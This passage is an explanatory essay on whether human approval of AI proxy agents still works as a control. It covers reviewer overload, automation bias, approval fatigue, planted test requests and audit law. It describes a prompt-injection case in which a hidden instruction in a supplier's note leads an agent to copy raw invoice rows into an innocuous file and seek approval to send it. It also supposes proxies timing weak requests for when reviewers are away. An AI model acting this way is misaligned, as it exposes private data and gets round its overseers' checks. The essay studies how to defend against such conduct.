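In Aghion and Tirole's main model, someone without the formal right to decide can gain real authority over a decision. A superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. If the superior succeeds, she chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, she accepts his suggestion, because overruling him without information might lead to a worse project. If neither succeeds, no project goes ahead.

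Let *E* be the probability that the superior is informed and *e* the probability that the subordinate is. The superior decides with probability *E*, and the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Now suppose the privacy reviewer is the superior, the proxy that prepares the package is the subordinate, and the proxy is informed on 90% of requests.

| | Reviewer informed on 80% of requests | Reviewer informed on 10% |
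|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides | 80% | 10% |
| The proxy in effect decides | 18% | 81% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 2% | 9% |

Overload alone could cause this change. Suppose the reviewer has 40 hours a month and needs two hours to understand each request. The reviewer can then understand 20 requests a month, which is 80% of them if 25 arrive, but only 10% if proxies make requests so easy to write that 200 arrive. Either way, nothing goes ahead without the reviewer's signature, so who decides would look the same in the company's records.

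The loss from overload depends on how closely the proxy's choices match the reviewer's. Suppose a request decided by the proxy is worth 95% as much to the company as one decided by an informed reviewer. Overload then reduces the average value of a request from 97% of the best possible to 87%, not counting the time spent on review. If the proxy's choices are worth only 60% as much, the average drops from 91% to 59%. A company that can't keep its reviewer informed therefore has more reason to make sure the proxy preparing the package doesn't work for the requester.

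Deadlines can have the same effect as overload. Aghion and Tirole mention that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the final documents before getting involved usually have to approve them. In their model, a superior is more likely to approve without checking when a decision is urgent, so a subordinate with a self-serving project may submit it late. A superior who suspects this would examine late proposals more carefully, and a privacy reviewer could do the same when a package arrives an hour before a deadline.

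Approving a request for call recordings can do serious harm, a risk that is central to a privacy review but missing from the basic model. The model assumes that the subordinate's suggestion never makes the superior worse off than doing nothing, so the superior can sensibly accept it without information. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the possible projects is harmful, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate supplies evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. An overloaded reviewer can therefore still use the veto to obtain information, by returning every package that lacks evidence the reviewer can check.

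### When conclusions arrive without their evidence

A package can contain many facts and still leave the reviewer uninformed. Suppose the support team's proxy checks 200 of 20,000 recordings and finds that a filter has removed the caller's name from 190. It reports, "Names removed, with some exceptions." The analysts' proxy shortens this to "Names removed," and the summary that reaches the reviewer reads, "No personal data." If the sample is typical, about 1,000 of the recordings still contain names.

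In their management classic *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) use the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from evidence and passing on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person can't judge how sound the conclusion is, so whoever summarised the evidence gains influence over the decision. Organisations can't avoid this entirely, since a reviewer who had to check all the evidence would never finish.

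AI agents can do the same. *LProp* (2026) explains that when one step passes on a result without its uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgement as reliable and miss a chance to check it. A confidence score doesn't fully solve the problem, because it leaves out the alternatives that somebody would need to revise the judgement. A reviewer would learn less from "95% confident" than from "Names remain in about one recording in twenty, mostly where callers spell them out." But longer explanations take more of the next agent's processing and the reviewer's time.

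The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied treated every file in a shared folder as current and authoritative. One user said it cited old or speculative notes "like it's the law of the land". A proxy that did the same could tell the reviewer that a draft privacy policy was in force. Every statement in a package should link to its source and show whether that source is a draft.

Even without AI, doubts can fail to reach the people with the formal authority to act on them, as happened at NASA before the space shuttle Columbia and its crew were lost in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found barriers that had blocked critical safety information and stifled professional disagreement, as well as an informal chain of command that worked outside the organisation's rules. In the board's view, NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam that damaged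 the shuttle.

*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) proposes a register that tracks each doubt as new evidence arrives. A doubt may be resolved or escalated, or it may expire when somebody makes a limited decision despite it. For the recordings, the register would list the names the filter missed, along with the evidence and any decision to continue. It should list first the doubts that could change the decision, because a list of 60 minor ones would add to the reviewer's overload.

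### What silence means

A company also has to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer in time. Suppose the reviewer reads 70% of requests before the deadline and, of those, approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

| If silence means | Good requests that pass | Bad requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 63% | 14% |
| Consent | 93% | 44% |

In a batch of 100 requests, 20 of them bad, treating silence as consent lets through 24 more good requests and six more bad ones. It is the better rule only if the harm from a bad request is less than four times the benefit from a good one. That might be true of small purchases but is unlikely for call recordings.

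The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to miss good and bad requests. But when silence means consent, a proxy with a weak request benefits from sending it while the reviewer is away. If the reviewer reads only 30% of bad requests in time, 76% of all bad requests pass. When silence means refusal, the proxy benefits from writing a clear request and sending a reminder. The time limit should count only the reviewer's working hours, since a 24-hour limit that starts on a Friday evening could expire before the reviewer returns.

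If silence counts as refusal, an approver can stop a request without reading it or giving a reason. The company can reduce this problem by sending unanswered requests to a named deputy. The deputy needs to be as independent of the requester as the reviewer is, and to have enough time to understand the request.

An agent's activity can also make silence harder to interpret. One user told Qadri and colleagues about a "bystander effect". When the agent reacted to a message in a group chat, coworkers assumed somebody was dealing with the problem and stopped replying, even though the agent wasn't helping. Another user said the agent's emoji reactions confused people, who used emoji to show they had seen or handled something. If the reviewer's proxy acknowledges a request, the analysts might think the review has begun. The system should show separately when the proxy received the request, when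 a person opened it and when that person decided.

### The case for fewer vetoes

Every human veto point delays good requests and blocks some of them. Feng and colleagues add that when information is too complex for a person to follow, that person may introduce errors an agent would have avoided. Vetoes can also discourage people from proposing anything. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate makes less effort to find good projects when the superior is more likely to overrule him. They conclude that a company should give its managers slightly more subordinates than they can supervise well, because an overloaded manager can't interfere too much.

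This argument is weaker for proxies than for people. A refusal doesn't make a proxy put less effort into its next request, and the company can instruct it to gather the same evidence every time. But the analysts may stop thinking of new studies if they expect a refusal. Aghion and Tirole also found that a subordinate whose aims differ from the superior's may share less information if the superior can overrule him. A proxy acting for a team whose aims differ from the reviewer's might do the same, which is another reason to list the facts that every requester must state.

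The costs of delay and blocked requests can be compared with the harm a veto prevents. Suppose that:

- 20 of 100 requests are bad, and the reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones;
- a good request is worth $1,000;
- review takes three days, and each day of delay costs $50 for a good request that passes;
- the reviewer's time costs $40 per request.

Removing the veto would benefit the company by $22,800: $8,000 from eight good requests that the reviewer now blocks, $10,800 from avoiding delays to the other 72, and $4,000 from saving the reviewer's time. But 16 more bad requests would go ahead, so the veto is worth keeping if a bad request does more than $1,425 of harm on average. A duplicate software licence probably doesn't do that much harm, while a leak of customers' phone calls could do far more.

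Suppose the reviewer is overloaded and approves 98% of good requests and 80% of bad ones, while the delay and review time stay the same. Dropping the veto would save $17,360 and let through only four more bad requests, so a bad request would have to do more than $4,340 of harm to justify keeping the veto. An ineffective veto makes the case for removal look stronger, but giving the reviewer fewer requests may be a better remedy.

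Some of the delay may also have causes other than the veto. In one case that Qadri and colleagues describe, a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document. The agent found one that a colleague had sent a month earlier but had been lost in the chat, and the team approved it. Better message handling removed the delay without removing the approval. In the example above, cutting the review from three days to one would lower the minimum harm that justifies the veto from $1,425 to $975.

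The best argument for fewer vetoes is that the remaining ones would be more effective. If rules or proxies handled 175 of the 200 requests that reach the reviewer each month, the reviewer could again be informed on 80% of the other 25. Whoever sorts the requests would then have real authority over the 175 the reviewer doesn't see, so the reviewer should write the sorting rules and check a few of the 175 at random. If several approvers check for the same risk, the company could also remove the duplicate checks, since Aghion and Tirole found that superiors who share the benefit of checking may each do less of it.

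A company doesn't have to make all these changes at once. Some of the teams that Qadri and colleagues studied treated the agent like a new employee and gave it low-stakes tasks until they trusted it. A company could start by having the reviewer sign every package of a certain kind and recording how often the reviewer changes or refuses one. If that almost never happens, limits set beforehand may be enough. But changes and refusals may also be rare because the reviewer has stopped reading the packages, and the company should rule that out before it removes the veto.

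## Checking that human approval still works as a control

An approval log looks the same whether the requests are good or the reviewer has stopped reading them. To tell the difference, a company has to know how review usually goes wrong, give the reviewer something worth reading, and test whether the reviewer still stops bad requests.

### How review decays

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias can affect a reviewer's first decision of the day, whereas approval fatigue builds up over many decisions.

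Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

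Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A proxy that prepares sound packages for months could earn the same trust from a privacy reviewer.

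The best figures on fatigue come from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

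Anthropic published these results when it was replacing most prompts with that automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own code and had little to lose. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 96 of the 238 that overreached and refused the other 60%. Because published catch rates are as far apart as 14% and 60%, a company can't rely on one of them and has to measure its own.

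How agents ask for approval also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users switched the prompts off and allowed everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue and deadlines more than agreement. A company that widens a proxy's mandate because the approver "always says yes" could be relying on approvals given without careful review.

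Internal approvals arrive less often than coding prompts, and a reviewer may spend two hours on one, so fatigue may set in more slowly. But German officials told Schmitz and colleagues that coworkers with heavy workloads saw overseeing imperfect digital tools as one more burden. If proxies multiply the number of requests, internal approvals will also become more like coding prompts, and fatigue may set in sooner.

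### When people do catch errors

People catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A privacy reviewer would probably notice that a package lists 18 months when the talks settled on 15, but would find it harder to notice that region, price plan and month together can identify a customer.

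Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, while a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong rejected fewer suggestions than those who only had to click. They let more errors through, but also rejected fewer correct figures. The effect was small, but it is a reason not to require a long justification for a refusal and only a click for an approval. The form could ask for one sentence of justification for either decision.

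Reviewers also seem to do better at work they know. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. The four without it all used experts doing tasks that matched their work, while most of the nine used online workers or experts on unfamiliar tasks. The radiologists are an exception, since reading mammograms is their job.

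Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of permission prompts for single commands, Anthropic reports. Some of those rejected plans surely reflect a change of mind about the goal, not a fault in the plan, but a plan does give people something to disagree with before the work is done. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* also reviews selectively. He lets the automated check handle all his own coding but goes back to reviewing by hand when the agent's work touches other teams.

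Experienced users may still be overseeing agents even when they approve fewer actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That works for code, which a person can watch being written and then revert, but not for a release of customer records.

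*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that supports two other conditions. People rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it, and explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. When checking is hard, explanations may do nothing or even increase trust in wrong answers, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports of medical AI. A link to ten sample rows is therefore more useful to someone reviewing a data request than a fluent paragraph on why the request is safe.

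### What the approver must see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what to show an approver. In one of its scenarios, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a person can see the problem only by connecting the file to what went into it and to the user's original restriction.

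The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four displays. Each volunteer judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the display showed | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
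| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the facts, but even with the best display they approved almost a quarter of the bad requests. The last display contained nothing that the log lacked, so its advantage over the log could only come from how it organised the facts. That advantage was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but it is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The last display didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either display. The volunteers were unpaid, came from social media and had no stake in the outcome, so the figures for privacy reviewers could be quite different.

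For the analytics request, a statement of the combined effect might read: "This file was built from unedited complaint texts. Approval sends it to nine analysts." Like the statements in the experiment, it describes what will happen and leaves the judgement to the reviewer. The reviewer's packet also needs other things, some better supported by evidence than others.

| Item in the packet | In the analytics request | Evidence that it helps |
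|---|---|---|
| Exact terms | 15 months, which fields, which recipients, deletion after a year | Direct: fewer bad approvals than with a short description |
| Original evidence | The analysts' own explanation, and sample rows from the cleaned file | Direct for a log of what the agent did, indirect for the rest |
| Rejected alternatives | The analysts turned down 12 months, and why | None found |
| Objections raised | The support team's proxy warned that free-text boxes contain names | None found |
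| Earlier refusals | The reviewer refused a similar request in March | None found |

The last three items are still worth including because the reviewer can't otherwise know about them and each could change the decision. A rejected offer of 12 months shows that a smaller release was possible. An objection helps the reviewer see where to look, and an earlier refusal is a reason to check what has changed. But nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers who see these items refuse more bad requests, and a longer packet adds to the reviewer's workload. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rated their workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 27 with the short description and 43 or 44 with the two fullest displays. A company could put the terms, the combined effect and any unresolved objection on one page and link to the rest.

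Software should fill in the packet from records of what happened, because a proxy's own account may leave out what matters. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files went into which others. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so reviewers would never have seen roughly one in nine. The monitor can return "allowed", "forbidden" or "unknown". Keeping "unknown" separate makes sense for approvals too, because a blank field labelled "no record of who cleaned this file" prompts a question better than a green tick does. The system also ties each approval to the exact action the person saw.

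The order in which the reviewer sees things is easy to change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The reviewer could read the analysts' explanation and the terms, note "probably refuse, because of the free text", and only then open the proxy's analysis. An auditor could also compare the note with the final decision.

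### Measuring whether the approval stops anything

Most of what a company can count about its reviewers has more than one explanation.

| Measure | What a worrying change looks like | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | The reviewer refuses fewer requests | The requests have improved |
| Edit rate | The reviewer stops changing terms | The proxies have learned what the reviewer wants |
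| Time spent | Decisions take seconds | The packet has become easier to read |
| Reversals | The company regrets more of its approvals | Somebody has started looking for mistakes |
| Test requests caught | The reviewer approves more planted faults | The tests have become harder |

Review time is a limited measure of scrutiny. Beck and colleagues found no correlation between the time participants took and their accuracy. After controlling for participants' attitudes and backgrounds, they found that slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people decided faster with the linked display than with the plain log and, if anything, made better decisions. A very short time is still informative, since nobody can read a 12-page packet in eight seconds. Above that, more time doesn't reliably mean more scrutiny, and the recorded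 time may include periods when the reviewer was away.

Reversals come closest to what the company cares about, but they arrive late, and they depend on somebody finding the harm.

The refusal rate is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose 20% of requests are bad, and the reviewer refuses 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The refusal rate is then 24%. If it has dropped to 13.5% a year later, the drop could have two quite different causes.

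| | Bad requests per 100 | Bad ones refused | Good ones refused | Refusal rate | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80% | 10% | 24% | 4 |
| Requests improve | 5 | 80% | 10% | 13.5% | 1 |
| The reviewer stops concentrating | 20 | 47.5% | 5% | 13.5% | 10.5 |

The company can't tell a careful reviewer from an inattentive one by its approval log, although the inattentive one lets through ten times as many bad requests. It can tell them apart by sending test requests with deliberate faults. A careful reviewer would catch about 80% of these, and an inattentive one fewer than half.

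A test request looks like any other but contains a fault the company planted, such as an attachment that still includes customers' names. If the reviewer approves it, software blocks the approval before anyone acts on it. Anthropic's dangerous commands worked this way. The testers saw an altered prompt, and nothing dangerous ever ran. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors like these canaries and regard a missed one as direct evidence that judgement has worsened.

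Suppose the reviewer catches 14 of 20 test requests in a year. The catch rate is 70%, but 20 is a small number. With *p* = 0.7, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 48% to 85%.

The result is therefore consistent with a reviewer who misses half of all such faults or one who misses about one in seven. It rules out the 14% catch rate of Anthropic's testers but can't establish a modest decline. If the reviewer had caught 18 of 20 the year before, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one between the two results about one time in four.

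Around 80 tests would narrow the range to about ten percentage points either side. At two hours per request, though, they would take 160 hours, or four months for a reviewer who has 40 hours a month for this work. Twenty tests would take one month. A company with several reviewers can pool their results to get a more precise figure for the approval step as a whole and avoid ranking individuals on a handful of cases. Some misses are serious enough to investigate individually, whatever the average result. If a reviewer approves a test that would have sent out card numbers, for example, the company should find out why that week.

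The choice of faults determines what the rate means. If every test contains a wrong date, the company will measure the kind of error that Beck and colleagues' participants caught most often. The set should include faults that take some knowledge to recognise, such as:

- a table that has no names but could identify customers in combination with data the analysts already hold;
- a claim that the evidence in the packet doesn't support;
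- a request that the reviewer refused in March, reworded with the same terms.

Where a test enters the process also determines what it measures. A test that starts with the requester's proxy measures the whole chain, because the approver's proxy may catch the fault before the reviewer sees it. A company that wants to know whether its human veto works needs some tests that go straight into the reviewer's queue, because those measure the reviewer alone. Someone outside both teams should write the tests, use invented customers and keep a list of them. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when, and should hear the result soon after each one.

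A reviewer who refused everything would score 100% on catching bad requests. Hossain and colleagues therefore reported approvals of harmless requests alongside approvals of bad ones. A company can do something similar by having a second person re-examine a few real refusals each quarter.

All these measures change behaviour once people know about them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers can reuse the data to judge performance, and that people will start working to improve their scores. For example, a reviewer scored on edits can make trivial ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed tests as a reason for a break, a rotation or retraining, and having people regularly do the underlying work without AI so that they keep the knowledge that review depends on. For the privacy reviewer, that could mean assessing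 one request a month from the raw files.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a consequence for the process rather than the reviewer. Under its scheme, an agent counts as having human approval only if the logs show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit and sometimes reject. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, the institution must classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help when unsure, regardless of the software settings. For the analytics request, a run of missed tests would mean treating the privacy step as automated. The company would then have to ask whether it would have let a proxy release these records by itself.

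### What auditors and the law accept as review

Most US-listed companies assess their controls using *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* (2013), published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five US accounting and finance associations. The framework covers operations and legal compliance as well as financial reporting, so it applies to all three approvals in the analytics request. Companies choose whether to follow it, but GAO's federal standards, which have the same structure, are binding on US federal agencies. Under COSO, a control must be both present and functioning. Competent people with enough authority must carry it out on time and follow up on what they find, and the company must keep evaluating whether it works, for example by running a program of test requests.

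US audit standards are stricter about proof but cover less. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, and its standard AS 2201 requires auditors to test whether a control is well designed and operates as designed. They have to consider whether the person performing the control has the necessary authority and competence, and they can't rely only on asking that person. In a 2013 practice alert, the board's staff warned that a manager's signature on a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective. Auditors should look at what the reviewer compared, what would have led the reviewer to investigate, and what happened to the items that stood out. They also need evidence that the reports the reviewer relied on were accurate and complete.

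That last point would matter a great deal where a proxy writes the summary, because a careful review of a wrong summary is still a weak control. But these standards apply only to controls over financial reporting. They might cover the budget owner's consent to a large contract, but they don't cover the privacy reviewer's consent, so the PCAOB's approach is only a useful comparison there.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year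 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks of this kind contain little about whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

Most internal approvals are not high-risk uses under the act, so a proxy that negotiates the release of complaint records or a storage budget would normally fall outside Article 14. However, Annex III lists AI that helps decide on hiring, promotion or dismissal, or that monitors and evaluates workers, as high-risk. Article 14 could therefore apply directly if the analysts used the support team's notes to rate individual employees, or if a proxy handled managers' requests for promotions.

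The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, but set no threshold for "strongly". European data protection regulators had already advised in 2018 that the rule still applies when human involvement is only a token gesture, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

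The ruling concerns decisions about individuals, so it doesn't govern whether one team may use another team's records. It could apply to an internal approval that significantly affects an employee, such as a dismissal. It could also apply to how the company uses the analysts' scores after the analytics request is approved. If the support team used the scores only to choose whose call to answer first, the effect on customers would probably be too small for the ruling to apply. But if the company used them to decide which customers could keep paying by instalments, a manager who signed off by simply following the score might not be enough to make it a human decision.
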